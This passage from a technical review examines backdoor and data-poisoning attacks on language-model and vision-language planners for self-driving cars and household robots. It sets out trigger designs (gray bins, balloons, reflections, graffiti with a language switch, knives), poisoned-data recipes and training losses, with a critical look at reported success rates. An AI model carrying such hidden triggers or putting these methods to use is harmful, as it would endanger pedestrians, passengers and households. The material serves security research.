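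The city figures measure how the planner reacts to text. To build the tests, Jiao and colleagues had GPT-4 insert a sentence about a gray bin, or about a near miss, into descriptions of 50 nuScenes scenes, so no camera had to detect a bin. On a real street, the perception front end would have to notice the bin and report its color and position. If a captioning model wrote only "an obstacle ahead", the attack might fail. One of the sample sentences they gave GPT-4 also puts the bin on the right side of the road, where accelerating past it could be harmless.

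### What the boundary scenes and formats contribute

To see which parts of the design mattered, Jiao and colleagues added them one at a time for GPT-3.5 in the city.

| Training data | Attack success rate | False activation rate | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three parts | 94% | 96% | 66% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 80% | 72% | 60% |
| Rewriting and boundary scenes | 18% | 10% | 54% |
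| Rewriting, boundary scenes and two reasoning formats | 78% | 12% | 64% |

Without any of the parts, the model accelerated about as often for near misses as for gray bins. It had apparently learned to speed up at almost any object in the road. Boundary scenes suppressed both this behavior and the backdoor, and the attack's success rate fell to 18%. Only the two formats restored the attack without bringing back the false activations.

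The gap between the two rates shows this more clearly. It was −2 points with none of the parts, 8 with rewriting, 8 when boundary scenes were then added, and 66 when the formats were also added. Each figure comes from 50 scenes and a single model, but the jump from 8 to 66 is too large to be noise. The formats can't produce this effect alone, because the "law does not apply" opening appears only in boundary scenes.

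Jiao and colleagues used two gray-bin scenes for every boundary scene by default. They found that an attacker could raise this ratio to make the attack succeed more often, but false activations also became more common.

### Why a scene is harder to learn than a word

A phrase such as "in arcane parlance" is always the same few tokens and hardly ever occurs in clean driving data, so nothing in the rest of the training set contradicts the behavior it is meant to trigger. A gray bin in the road, by contrast, can be described in many ways, most of which also fit harmless scenes, and the model learns from the clean data to slow down for obstacles.

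Jiao and colleagues also blame the abstract trigger and the small amount of poisoned data. The scene attack used only 63 altered samples, counting the boundary scenes, but they report that four poisoned samples in a set of about 50 are enough for a word trigger. If the clean training data was the 50 nuScenes scenes they list, the attacker altered more than half of the training set. They did not look for the smallest number of altered samples that would work. On this evidence, scene triggers are better suited to a model's supplier than to an outside attacker.

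Driving models without a language model have similar trouble. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) tested triggers on models that predict the paths of road users. One trigger was another car's braking pattern. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the predicted path was still off by more than 6.4 meters on average, only about 2 meters better than for a model that had never seen the trigger. A car in a particular position worked only a little better as a trigger. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the dataset already contained cars in those positions without the target behavior, which weakened the backdoor.

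Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, used the maneuvers of other cars to trigger backdoors in driving agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). In one example, the victim suddenly turns left when two cars overtake it at the same time. Agents trained on only that trigger also turned when just one car overtook.

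Chen and colleagues also used near misses to stop agents from confusing similar situations with the trigger. They wrote each trigger as a formula that states which region of the road each car must reach and within which time window. Software scores every simulated run by how well it satisfies the formula. Runs with a positive score become triggers, and runs that score below a set threshold become near misses, in which the agent learns to keep driving normally. Since these agents don't process language, this confusion is probably not unique to language models.

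### A kitchen as the trigger

In the household simulator, Jiao and colleagues used the kitchen as the trigger. Whenever a task involves the kitchen, the planner adds steps that put a knife on the bed. If someone asks the robot to wash a dish, the planner first writes a normal program for walking to the kitchen, finding a plate and putting it in the sink. It then checks this plan, finds the walk to the kitchen and appends the steps with the knife. The user doesn't have to mention the kitchen, because the planner's own output contains the trigger.

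The attack succeeded 85% of the time. The backdoored planner fully completed 67% of its ordinary tasks and the cleanly fine-tuned one completed 40%, but Jiao and colleagues used a separate set of tasks for the scene attack, so the two figures are not comparable. They presumably did this because so many household tasks involve the kitchen. They give no false activation rate for this case.

The kitchen has the same drawback as a common phrase when used as a trigger. It comes up so often in normal use that a family would find a knife in the bed on the first day. An attacker would want something rarer, such as a particular combination of room and object.

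### A sequence of the robot's own actions

Obidov and colleagues, at Michigan Technological University, used a rare sequence of the robot's own past movements as the trigger, rather than something in its surroundings. Their planner steers a four-legged robot out of a room. At each step, software condenses the laser scan into a list of openings with their widths and distances, and the language model outputs one movement command. The prompt also includes the robot's recent actions, which help it avoid going in circles.

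Write Hₜ for the list of recent actions at step t, T for the trigger sequence and a* for the target behavior. The planner's next action aₜ is then

- a*, if T occurs in Hₜ;
- the action it would normally choose, otherwise.

The attacker sells a customized controller as an online service and writes a rule into its system prompt that triggers an emergency stop after a clockwise turn, a sidestep to the right and a sidestep to the left. Customers can send the controller tasks but can't see its full instructions. Whether such a rule counts as a backdoor or as a form of prompt injection depends on the definition.

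Obidov and colleagues tested three simulated Unitree robots (Go1, Go2 and A1) with three planners (Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2-72B) in rooms with one, two or four doors. They ran each combination ten times with the trigger and ten times without it, for 270 trials of each kind. The attack succeeded in 269 of the triggered trials. In the other, the robot started so close to a door that it left before the trigger came. Without the trigger, the robot left the room in 240 trials (89%).

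The near-perfect success rate is weaker evidence than it seems because Obidov and colleagues wrote the three movements into the robot's action history by hand after 20 steps, instead of waiting for the robot to make them. The trials therefore mainly test whether a capable model follows an explicit instruction. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the robot failed to leave within four minutes, which also happened in 11% of trials without the trigger.

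The experiments did not compare the robot's controller with one that lacked the hidden rule, so it is unclear whether the rule itself made the robot worse at its task. Some of the 30 failures without an inserted trigger could be accidental activations, if the robot happened to make the three movements in order. A sidestep to the right followed by one to the left returns the robot to where it started, so a planner would mostly do this when stuck. The experiments also did not test near misses, such as the same movements in a different order or with another movement in between, which would have shown how precisely the models apply the rule.

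An attacker who does not interfere with the running system would have to wait for the sequence to occur or arrange obstacles that cause it. The study did not measure how often either would work. It also tested only the emergency stop, although Obidov and colleagues name a collision as another possible target.

### Rough ground and starting poses

The same group's follow-up, *StepTrigger* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026), replaced the action sequence with a dense patch of small stones or low spikes that an attacker can lay on the floor. When a simulated Go1 walks across the patch, the pressure on its feet changes in a characteristic way. A fine-tuned VLM planner receives a summary of the pressure readings with its map and then starts choosing waypoints toward a blue cylinder that represents a person.

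Foot pressure is noisy, and bumping into a wall or stopping suddenly can also produce odd readings. Zhang and colleagues therefore included such events in the training data as near misses, paired with the correct waypoint. The planner behaved normally in 98.75% of clean samples and 92.5% of near misses, and the backdoor activated in 76.25% of samples from the patch. These results are close to those of BALD's scene attack with GPT-3.5 in the city, which had 78% success and 12% false activation. All three of Zhang and colleagues' percentages would fit sets of 80 samples. They come from an offline test of single decisions, so they do not measure how often the robot would reach the person. The attack also requires a planner that receives foot-pressure data, which on many robots goes only to the software that controls the legs.

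A robot arm's starting pose is a much more dependable trigger. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the data for fine-tuning vision-language-action models so that the arm fails at its task when its six joints start at particular angles. They searched for a pose that differs as little as possible from the usual one but still activates the backdoor. Because the attacker can't see the victim's model, they used a small stand-in model for the search. On a real arm, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across five models and five tasks.

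Part of the difference is that any failure counted as a success, which is an easier goal than causing a chosen maneuver. The pose also reaches the model as six numbers that do not depend on lighting or a caption, so in this respect it is more like a rare word than a scene. However, someone has to set the arm to that pose, and Guo and colleagues assume this is a maintenance technician who calibrates the arm. The attack therefore requires a person with physical access, but no break-in to the software.

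## Objects, graffiti and reflections as triggers in driving models

BALD's gray trash bin could activate the backdoor only if the perception front end included the bin in its text description of the scene. A VLM receives the camera image directly, so its triggers can also be details that a text description would usually omit, such as graffiti on a wall or a faint reflection.

Researchers have tested objects, graffiti and reflections as triggers on vision-language models that answer driving questions, and on one related kind of model. They used stored images and scored text answers or predicted paths, so no vehicle moved. The backdoored planners that did move a vehicle either responded to typed commands, as Xie and Wei-Kocsis's "robot car" did, or wrote code.

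### Objects edited into street scenes

Ni and colleagues presented the BadVLMDriver attack at a 2024 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. It used five everyday objects as triggers: a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant. The target behavior was either sudden braking, which could cause a rear-end collision, or sudden acceleration. Anydoor, an earlier attack on VLMs, adds a computed noise pattern to the image file, so the attacker has to alter the image between the camera and the model. BadVLMDriver doesn't require this because its triggers are physical objects in the street.

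The attacker needs thousands of training images that show the object in traffic, and photographing them would be slow. Ni and colleagues used an image-editing model, InstructPix2Pix, to add the object to 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes. They showed each edited image to the clean VLM and asked for the safe action. A language model then replaced the action in the answer with the target behavior and kept the other words, so the answer still matched the street in the image. An open model with 7 billion parameters made these replacements about as well as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

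Each poisoned image is paired with the unedited image and the clean model's answer to it. The two images differ mainly in the object, which helps the model learn to link the object to the changed answer.

Write x for an original image, q for the driving question and y for the clean model's answer. The edited image is x̂ and the rewritten answer is ŷ. The VLM gives answer y the probability p(y | x, q). Training minimizes the blended loss

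L = −α Σ log p(ŷ | x̂, q) − (1 − α) Σ log p(y | x, q).

The first sum runs over the poisoned images and is small when the model gives the rewritten answers a high probability. The second sum is the same calculation over the clean twins. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the backdoor counts relative to normal behavior. At α = 0 the model learns no backdoor, and at α = 1 it trains only on poisoned answers. Ni and colleagues tried seven values and found that those between 1/6 and 2/3 gave the best balance. At 5/6 and above, the model often recommended the target behavior on ordinary images.

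The attack poisoned half of the 6,000 training samples. A supplier who trains the model could do this, but an outsider could hardly get that many poisoned samples into a carmaker's data.

### Results on edited images and real photographs

Ni and colleagues tested the attack by editing the objects into 1,000 other nuScenes images, and measured false activation on the unedited versions. The table gives the attack success rate for each model and target behavior, and the last column gives the range of the four false activation rates.

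| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, brake | LLaVA-1.5, accelerate | MiniGPT-4, brake | MiniGPT-4, accelerate | False activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3% | 87.6% | 74.2% | 66.8% | 0–3.7% |
| Balloon | 80.4% | 89.5% | 71.0% | 78.7% | 0–2.9% |
| Football | 70.5% | 65.2% | 67.4% | 66.4% | 0.2–3.5% |
| Rose | 67.6% | 70.1% | 57.1% | 60.7% | 0.3–2.6% |
| Fire hydrant | 65.3% | 57.8% | 65.2% | 64.7% | 0–2.3% |

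The attack's average success rate is about 74% for LLaVA-1.5 and 67% for MiniGPT-4. Ni and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because training changed the language model inside LLaVA-1.5 but left the one inside MiniGPT-4 frozen. Both are early VLMs, and the figures for current models are likely to differ.

A weakness of these tests is that the same editing model made the training and test images. Such a model tends to leave small traces across the whole picture, so a VLM could score well by recognizing edited images, without having learned anything about footballs.

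Real photographs have no such traces. Ni and colleagues took some photographs themselves, found others online, and tested LLaVA-1.5 on them. With 100 photographs of people holding a balloon, the model recommended sudden acceleration 92% of the time and sudden braking 70% of the time. For the football, both rates were 92%, or 23 out of 25 photographs. For the cone, the paper reports 70% for braking and 65% for acceleration. It says these rates also come from 25 photographs, but 25 photographs can only give multiples of 4%. Both rates would fit a set of 20.

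The balloon result is the best evidence for the attack, and with 100 photographs the true rate probably lies between 85% and 96%. However, the test had no matching set of photographs without balloons. The model had trained only on nuScenes images, so it might recommend acceleration for many unfamiliar street photographs even without a balloon, though this is not very likely. The paper's summary reports the 92% alongside a false activation rate of 0.3% "in real-world data", but the 0.3% seems to come from the clean nuScenes images. The main nuScenes results give 1.1% for the same trigger and behavior.

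Ni and colleagues also didn't test near misses, such as a basketball instead of a football, or a child with a kite instead of a balloon. Footballs and held balloons are rare in ordinary street images, so a low false activation rate on those images doesn't show whether similar objects would set off the backdoor. In BALD's scene attack, near misses still activated the backdoor 12% of the time after training meant to prevent this.

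Clean performance is also uncertain. The backdoored models lost less than half a percentage point on VQAv2 and GQA, two general tests of answering questions about images. But neither test is about driving, so a model could get somewhat worse at choosing maneuvers without scoring lower on either test.

The failures on real photographs were mostly in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles. The project page by Ni and colleagues has three demonstrations, and in each the VLM only suggests braking or accelerating. Whether a car would act on the suggestion depends on the planning module that receives it.

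### What the clean twins contribute

Ni and colleagues removed parts of the training method to see what each part did. They ran these tests on LLaVA-1.5, with the football and the balloon as triggers for both target behaviors.

| Training data | Attack success rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten answers and clean twins | 65–83% | 0.3–1.1% |
| One fixed answer and clean twins | 95–97% | 35–83% |
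| Rewritten answers, no clean twins | 98–100% | 96–100% |

When trained without the clean twins, the model recommended the target behavior for almost every image, as expected, since every answer in its training data did too. The experiment shows that the attacker needs clean data, but not that the clean images have to be twins of the poisoned ones. Testing that would require training on the same number of unrelated clean images, which Ni and colleagues don't report doing.

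Even with clean twins, the models trained on the fixed answer gave the target behavior for at least a third of ordinary images. Ni and colleagues suspect that a model overfits to a single short sentence and then repeats it regardless of the image. Varied answers therefore help an attacker considerably, and a language model can generate them easily. When Ni and colleagues retrained the football model on 3,000 clean images, attack success fell close to zero.

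### Reflections that delay the answer

A backdoor can also do harm by delaying a correct answer. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained VLMs to put a long, irrelevant passage before the answer whenever a faint reflection appeared in the image. The passage was either the start of a funny story or a notice that the model was out of date, and the model then answered the driving question as usual.

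The reflections are digital. If x is the camera image and r is a picture of some object, the altered image is

x′ = x + b (r ⊗ k).

Here k is a small grid of weights, and ⊗ is convolution, which replaces each pixel of r with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. This imitates how a pane of glass reflects an object. The strength b is a random number between 0.1 and 0.3, which keeps the overlay faint. Liu and colleagues used pictures of people, bicycles, cars, motorbikes, buses and birds for r.

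The researchers poisoned 10% of the training images in DriveLM, a collection of driving questions and answers based on nuScenes. Each sample has images from six cameras, and the reflection appeared only in the front camera's image. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters and LLaMA-Adapter with 7 billion, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the added passage.

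Qwen2-VL had both the lowest success rate, 0% with a reflected person and the funny story, and the highest, 45.8% with a reflected car and the update notice. The notice worked better overall, appearing on average in about a third of each model's triggered answers across the six objects, while the story appeared in 5% of Qwen2-VL's and 21% of LLaMA-Adapter's. With a reflected bicycle and the notice, success was 38.5% for Qwen2-VL and 42.9% for LLaMA-Adapter. The paper's discussion swaps these two numbers, but two of its tables list 42.9% for LLaMA-Adapter.

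This backdoor is much weaker than BadVLMDriver's, though more poison strengthened it. For LLaMA-Adapter and the bicycle, the success rate rose from 3% at a poisoning rate of 5% to 71% at 20%. The exact figures are doubtful, however, because two separately trained models are unlikely to agree as closely as these do. The story and the notice have the same success rates and answer-quality scores to the second decimal place at poisoning rates of 5%, 15% and 20%, although they differ at 10%.

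Liu and colleagues give no false activation rate, which matters a lot for this trigger because windshields reflect things all the time. Models trained on one reflected object also responded to others, especially similar ones, such as a bicycle and a motorbike. A backdoor trained on the front camera worked 43% of the time when the reflection was in that camera and 37% when it was in the rear camera. Responding to such varied reflections helps an attacker who can't control what the glass reflects, but it also means that ordinary sunlight might set off the backdoor during testing.

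### How far the car travels in the added time

Liu and colleagues counted words but did not time the delay. In their example, LLaMA-Adapter wrote an average of 176.7 words for clean images and 228.8 for images with a reflected motorbike, when the added passage was the funny story. The attack succeeded on only 28% of the images with the motorbike. If the other answers kept their usual length, the average increase of 52.1 words means that successful attacks added an average of about 186 words each (52.1 / 0.28).

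The distance that a car covers while the model writes is

d = v · w · c / g,

where v is the car's speed, w is the number of words, c is the number of tokens per word and g is the number of tokens that the model generates per second. A typical value of c for English is 1.3. For g, a fast case comes from *RAD-LAD* (2026), in which a language-based planner took 43 milliseconds without text and 102 milliseconds with ten tokens. This works out to about 170 tokens per second. A 7-billion-parameter model on a modest car computer would be slower, and 50 tokens per second is an assumption for that case. The table uses a speed of 50 km/h.

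| Text | At 170 tokens per second | At 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Average addition over all triggered images (52 words) | 0.4 s, 6 m | 1.4 s, 19 m |
| Addition when the attack succeeds (about 186 words) | 1.4 s, 20 m | 4.8 s, 67 m |
| Ordinary answer without a reflection (177 words) | 1.4 s, 19 m | 4.6 s, 64 m |

An extra 20 meters is easily enough to hit a pedestrian. But the last row is a problem for the attack's premise, because a car that waits for 177 words before it brakes is unsafe even without a backdoor, and no sensible developer would build one. A planner meant for real traffic would give short answers, so a long passage would stand out more.

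The harm also depends on whether the action must wait for the text. In *TacitVLA* (2026), a driving model that didn't wait produced its action in 127 milliseconds, compared with 269 for a version that wrote out its reasoning first. Longer text would not slow the first design. Developers could also limit the length of the answer, but that alone might make matters worse, because the irrelevant passage comes first and the limit would cut off the driving decision.

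*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) shows how slow responses affect a real car, though it did not involve an attack. General-purpose models steered a Toyota Corolla around a course of cones at a few meters per second or less. While a model computed its next command, the car kept moving until the previous one ran out, then braked. The median time from a model's previous action to its next driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. With Astra, the car typically traveled about 4 meters between the camera image and the command based on it.

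Only one of the 11 attempts reached the finish, and Ramabadran and colleagues count delay among the causes of failure. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 ordered a gentle turn 20 seconds after its last look at the course, and the safety driver had to brake. The car stops when a command runs out, which would limit the damage from a delay attack at walking pace, but an unexpected stop on a highway is also dangerous.

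### Graffiti together with a change of language

An attacker can make a trigger more specific by requiring two unrelated things at once. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* presents GLA, an attack whose trigger combines graffiti in the camera's view with a driving question in a different language, such as Chinese instead of English. Neither looks suspicious, because an image generator adds the graffiti to walls and barriers without altering cars or pedestrians, and the translated question keeps its meaning.

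The target behavior is a fixed piece of text at the start of the answer, so this test also evaluated only the models' text output. The two victim models are small, with 235 million and 769 million parameters. The paper calls them DriveVLM, which is also the name of a different driving system, but it cites Gopalkrishnan, Greer and Trivedi (2024). *Multi-Frame, Lightweight & Efficient Vision-Language Models for Question Answering in Autonomous Driving*, the cited work, introduced models of exactly these sizes as EM-VLM4AD.

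At poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, the attack succeeded 75%, 85% and 100% of the time on the smaller model and 75%, 95% and 100% on the larger. The averages are 86.7% for the smaller model and 90% for the larger. The paper also covers models trained on only one half of the trigger. The table shows averages over the three poisoning rates.

| Trigger in training and testing | Success, smaller model | False activation, smaller model | Success, larger model | False activation, larger model |
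|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 30.0% | 0.86% | 11.7% | 2.05% |
| Language only | 85.0% | 0.36% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Both | 86.7% | 0.19% | 90.0% | 0% |

The success rates behind these averages are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each comes from about 20 triggered questions. If so, the 75% at the lowest poisoning rate is 15 out of 20, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The smaller model's false activation rates are consistent with test sets of 180 to 195 clean questions, which would make the difference between 0.36% and 0.19% two false activations versus one. The paper cites this difference as evidence that the graffiti filters out false alarms, but a difference of one question is far too small to support that.

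Asking the question in Chinese, without graffiti, triggered the backdoor about as often as the two combined, slightly less often on the smaller model and slightly more often on the larger. Graffiti alone worked poorly. A model trained on both together may well have learned to respond to the language and ignore the graffiti. Its training would not have discouraged this, because the loss covers only clean samples and samples with both parts of the trigger. No sample pairs just one part with a normal answer.

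The paper measures false activation only on clean inputs, so it doesn't show that the backdoor needs both halves of the trigger. Testing the combined model on each half separately would settle this. If the language alone is enough, the backdoor is much easier to discover, because anyone who tests the planner in Chinese will find it. The attacker would also have to change the language of the car's prompts, a difficulty that word triggers share.

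### Do the clean scores really improve?

GLA's most surprising claim is that the backdoor improves the model's performance on its normal task. For example, the larger model's average BLEU-4 score, which measures how many four-word sequences in an answer also occur in the reference answer, rose from 40.1 to 46.8. According to the paper, the graffiti and translated questions add variety to the training data and stop the model from overfitting.

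A simpler explanation is that GLA used a different training method from the baseline's, which could easily raise the scores without any poison. BLEU-4 and three other scores for the model "without attack" match those that Gopalkrishnan and colleagues published in 2024 to the second decimal place, for both model sizes, so the baseline seems to come from their paper and not from a new training run. They used a different image encoder and trained in two stages of six epochs (passes through the data), while GLA trained for 15 epochs. They also compressed their larger model and trained only 3.4% of its weights, which they blame for its lower scores.

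The GLA paper's tests of three older attacks support the same conclusion. At a poisoning rate of 10%, each of them raised the smaller model's BLEU-4 from 45.4 to between 47.9 and 48.0. GLA raised it to 48.3. One of the older attacks, BadNets, only adds a fixed patch to the image, and there is no obvious reason for that to improve driving answers.

Two scores fell on both models. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, fell from 72.0 to 70.1 on the smaller model and from 70.7 to 69.1 on the larger. CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive phrases, fell by about 0.1 on both, from a little over 3. The evidence supports the claim that the backdoor did no obvious damage to the wording of clean answers, but not that it improved them. None of these scores measures whether an answer would lead to safe driving.

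### A rider who vanishes from the predicted future

BadVLMDriver, the reflection attack and GLA all train the model on altered answers, which a careful reviewer of the training data could find. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, avoided this by attacking a video world model instead of a VLM. The world model predicts the next camera frames from recent ones and produces no text. A separate action module uses its internal prediction to choose waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next.

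The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet. Shuai and colleagues inserted the rider into four consecutive frames of nuScenes video and left the next four unaltered, with no rider. The model learns from such clips that these riders disappear. The frames it learns to predict are real footage, and the action module trains only on correct driving paths, so checking the recorded maneuvers would reveal nothing wrong.

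With 5% of the clips poisoned, the rider was missing from all four predicted frames in 92.5% of triggered tests. In 86.2% of all triggered tests, the action module also continued forward when it should have slowed or stopped. Without poisoning, the same system failed in both ways 12.5% of the time, so the backdoor accounts for most but not all of the failures. The attack's success rate fell to 64.8% in a looser test that included clips with the rider in only some of the four observed frames.

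Unlike Ni and colleagues, Shuai and colleagues tested objects that resembled the trigger. A rider in blue set off the full failure 24.6% of the time, and a yellow bicycle 31.4%. These rates are high for a backdoor that is supposed to stay hidden, and the trigger is a common sight in Chinese cities, where many couriers wear yellow. A test drive there would probably expose the backdoor within hours. Shuai and colleagues scored predicted waypoints on recorded clips, with no real or simulated driving, and counted a path as unsafe if it kept going forward.

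## Objects as triggers in household and manipulation robots

In the driving experiments with objects, the model received a stored image or a short clip and gave one answer or predicted one path. A household robot moves as it works, so it may see a trigger object such as a knife from across the room, then from above, then half hidden behind a bowl. To do harm with the knife, it also has to carry out a series of actions, most of which depend on the success of the previous one.

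The BEAT attack trains the planner itself to recognize a trigger object and then carry out a harmful plan. The TrojanRobot attack instead adds a hidden module that changes the planner's message to the robot's vision software, without altering the planner.

### What changes when the robot moves

In BadVLMDriver, the VLM had to recognize the trigger only once, but a robot's planner receives a new image after every action. A backdoored planner should work normally until the trigger comes into view, then switch immediately to the attacker's plan and keep following it even when the object is no longer in view.

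Even when a backdoor activates reliably, the robot may fail to carry out the attacker's task, because errors also add up over a long plan. If a plan has nine steps and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the plan succeeds 39% of the time (0.9⁹). A 78% success rate would require each step to work about 97% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and a robot can retry a failed grasp, so actual success rates may differ from these figures.

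Other sensors can also make a visual trigger less reliable. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) tested backdoors on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigated by camera and lidar. Triggers with a fixed appearance often failed because the attacker could change the camera image but not the other sensor readings. The paper's method, which learns triggers that vary at random and poisons the moments when a decision matters most, did better. The robot was trained by reinforcement learning and had no language model, so the result is only indirect evidence about language-model planners.

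### How BEAT builds its training scenes

Zhan, Ha and colleagues planted object triggers in VLMs that control simulated household robots (*BEAT*, 2025; published at ICLR 2026). As in BALD, the attacker publishes the poisoned model for others to download.

The experiments used two benchmarks. In VAB-OmniGibson, the planner chooses among 20 fairly basic actions, such as moving to an object or grasping it. The trigger is a kitchen knife, and the target behavior is to pick it up and put it on the sofa. In EB-ALFRED, the planner chooses among eight broader types of skill. The trigger is a vase, and the target behavior is to pick it up and drop it on the floor.

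At each step, the planner receives the user's instruction, a text record of past actions and feedback, and the current camera image. It doesn't receive earlier images because VLMs have trouble reasoning over many images. Once the knife is out of view, the planner must therefore rely on the text alone to identify that it was carrying out the attacker's plan. The knife benchmark probably makes this easier, since its prompt names the object in the robot's hand.

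Zhan and colleagues built three sets of training data:

- **Ordinary runs.** Several VLMs carried out household tasks in scenes without the trigger object, and the researchers kept the successful runs.
- **Triggered runs.** A VLM worked on an ordinary task in a scene that contained the object. When the object first came into view, a program with fixed rules took over and carried out the harmful plan. The researchers kept only the part after the takeover.
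- **Matched pairs.** The researchers removed the object from the scene and replayed the same actions up to the moment when it would have appeared. This gave them two images with the same history, one with the object and one without. They paired the first with the harmful action and the second with an ordinary action chosen by a VLM.

The training data contain 156 triggered runs for the knife, with 1,533 steps, from 16 placements in six scenes. For the vase, there are 733 runs with 1,646 steps, from 33 placements in 12 scenes. The harmful part therefore takes about ten steps for the knife and about two for the vase. Zhan and colleagues say that successful attacks took nine steps on average, which must mostly describe the knife.

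### Teaching the planner when to switch

The first training stage is ordinary fine-tuning on the normal and triggered runs together. It raises the probability the model assigns to the recorded action at each step. For the open models, triggered steps made up 23% to 50% of the data in this stage.

The second stage, *contrastive trigger learning*, uses the matched pairs in an adapted form of direct preference optimization, a method developers normally use to teach a chatbot which of two answers people prefer. Here it trains the model to choose the harmful action when the knife is in view and the ordinary action when it is not.

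Write h for the instruction and history, v for the image, a₁ for the preferred action and a₂ for the rejected one. π(a | h, v) is the probability that the model in training gives to action a, and π₀ is the same probability in a frozen copy from the end of the first stage. Training minimizes

L = −log σ( β log [π(a₁ | h, v) / π₀(a₁ | h, v)] − β log [π(a₂ | h, v) / π₀(a₂ | h, v)] ) − α log π(a₁ | h, v) / |a₁|.

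The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the preferred action becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the frozen copy. The constant β sets how strongly the loss reacts to these changes. The last term, with weight α, keeps the preferred action likely in absolute terms, which stops the model from producing nonsense. Dividing by the action's length in tokens, |a₁|, keeps long answers from dominating.

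Training on pairs forces the model to tell the image with the knife from the one without it. Let D be the expression inside σ when the harmful action is the preferred one. The first term is −log σ(D) for the image with the knife and −log σ(−D) for the image without it, because the two actions trade places. If the model ignored the knife, D would be the same for both images, and the two values would add up to at least 2 log 2, which is their sum at the start of training, when D = 0. The sum can fall below that only if D is larger with the knife than without it.

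Zhan and colleagues also mix in examples from the first stage, which help the model keep its general skill at household tasks. Only the last term has any effect for these examples.

### Results with and without the contrastive stage

Zhan and colleagues tested each model in 100 scenarios with the trigger object and 100 without it. In the table, an arrow points from the result after the first training stage to the result after both. GPT-4o went through only the first stage because OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't offer preference training with images.

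| Model and trigger | Attack success rate | False activation rate | Clean performance | Clean performance without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, knife | 47.6% → 77.9% | 7.0% → 0% | 10% → 18% | 17% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, vase | 40.2% → 59.2% | 22.5% → 0% | 17% → 34% | 32% |
| InternVL3-8B, knife | 46.5% → 74.1% | 50.0% → 0% | 11% → 23% | 19% |
| InternVL3-8B, vase | 69.0% → 80.8% | 81.3% → 0% | 16% → 26% | 24% |
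| GPT-4o, knife | 32.4% | 10.0% | 23% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, vase | 55.8% | 19.5% | 14% | 36% |

The biggest change is in false activation. After the first stage alone, InternVL3 behaved as if it had seen a vase in 81% of the scenarios without one, probably because the triggered runs contain only harmful actions, so the model can't learn from them how to behave before the object appears. The matched pairs provide those missing examples. They also restore clean performance, since the robot no longer spends time looking for a vase that isn't there.

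BEAT had no false activations in 100 scenarios, so its true rate is probably below about 4%. However, those scenarios lacked the trigger object, and the tests didn't include near misses, such as scissors instead of the knife or a jug instead of the vase. BALD's scene trigger and BadDreamer's delivery rider both had far higher false activation rates on near misses, and BEAT's rate might rise as well.

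The fully trained models completed one to four more ordinary tasks out of 100 than models without a backdoor, which is probably noise. All of these planners, with or without a backdoor, fail most of their tasks.

The attack success rates also need caution. Rates measured over 100 scenarios should be whole-number percentages, but only one of the ten is. Perhaps Zhan and colleagues left out runs in which the robot never saw the trigger object. If so, the success rate over all attempts would be lower than the reported one.

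To test the contrastive stage by itself, Zhan and colleagues skipped the first stage for Qwen2-VL with the knife trigger. The model still timed the switch almost perfectly, but it completed the harmful plan at most 67.6% of the time and only 3% or 4% of its ordinary tasks. Evidently the contrastive stage teaches the model when to switch, but it needs the first stage to learn how to carry out household tasks.

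The contrastive stage adds both new data and a new training objective, and it is unclear how much each contributes. Zhan and colleagues don't report ordinary fine-tuning on the matched images, which might have reduced false activations a good deal without any preference training. In BALD, adding near misses as ordinary examples suppressed the backdoor along with the false activations. This suggests that the objective does matter, but BALD's models worked from text and had far fewer examples.

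Attack success also depends on the values of α and β. For Qwen2-VL with the knife as the trigger, it was 78% at the best values and 59% to 74% at the others. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the method isn't very sensitive to these values, though a drop of 19 points seems fairly large. The contrastive stage also helps when poisoned data is scarce, raising attack success more than fivefold when there was only one triggered step for every ten ordinary ones.

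### Why GPT-4o was harder to poison

Even when trained on as many triggered steps as ordinary ones, GPT-4o at first never completed the harmful plan. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to its safety training. They then trained it further on data with a much higher share of *trigger steps*, the steps where the object first appears and the plan has to change, and obtained the rates in the table.

The main reason may be that trigger steps are a small part of the data, rather than safety training. Each run contains only one, and the remedy was to add more of them. Putting a knife on a sofa is also not an obviously harmful request out of context. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

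Zhan and colleagues planted the weaker backdoor in GPT-4o through a commercial service, without seeing the model's weights. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robot security, classes BEAT as requiring full access to the model, but only the contrastive stage, as Zhan and colleagues ran it, required that access.

### Knives in bathrooms and half-hidden vases

In training, the knives were in plausible places such as kitchen counters and living-room tables. Zhan and colleagues also tested five scenes with knives in unlikely places, including a bathroom, a garden and a supermarket. The backdoor activated 92.3% of the time over 27 tasks. This percentage would fit 24 out of 26 attempts, in which case the true rate could be between about 76% and 98%. The robot may have put the knife on a sofa less often than the backdoor activated.

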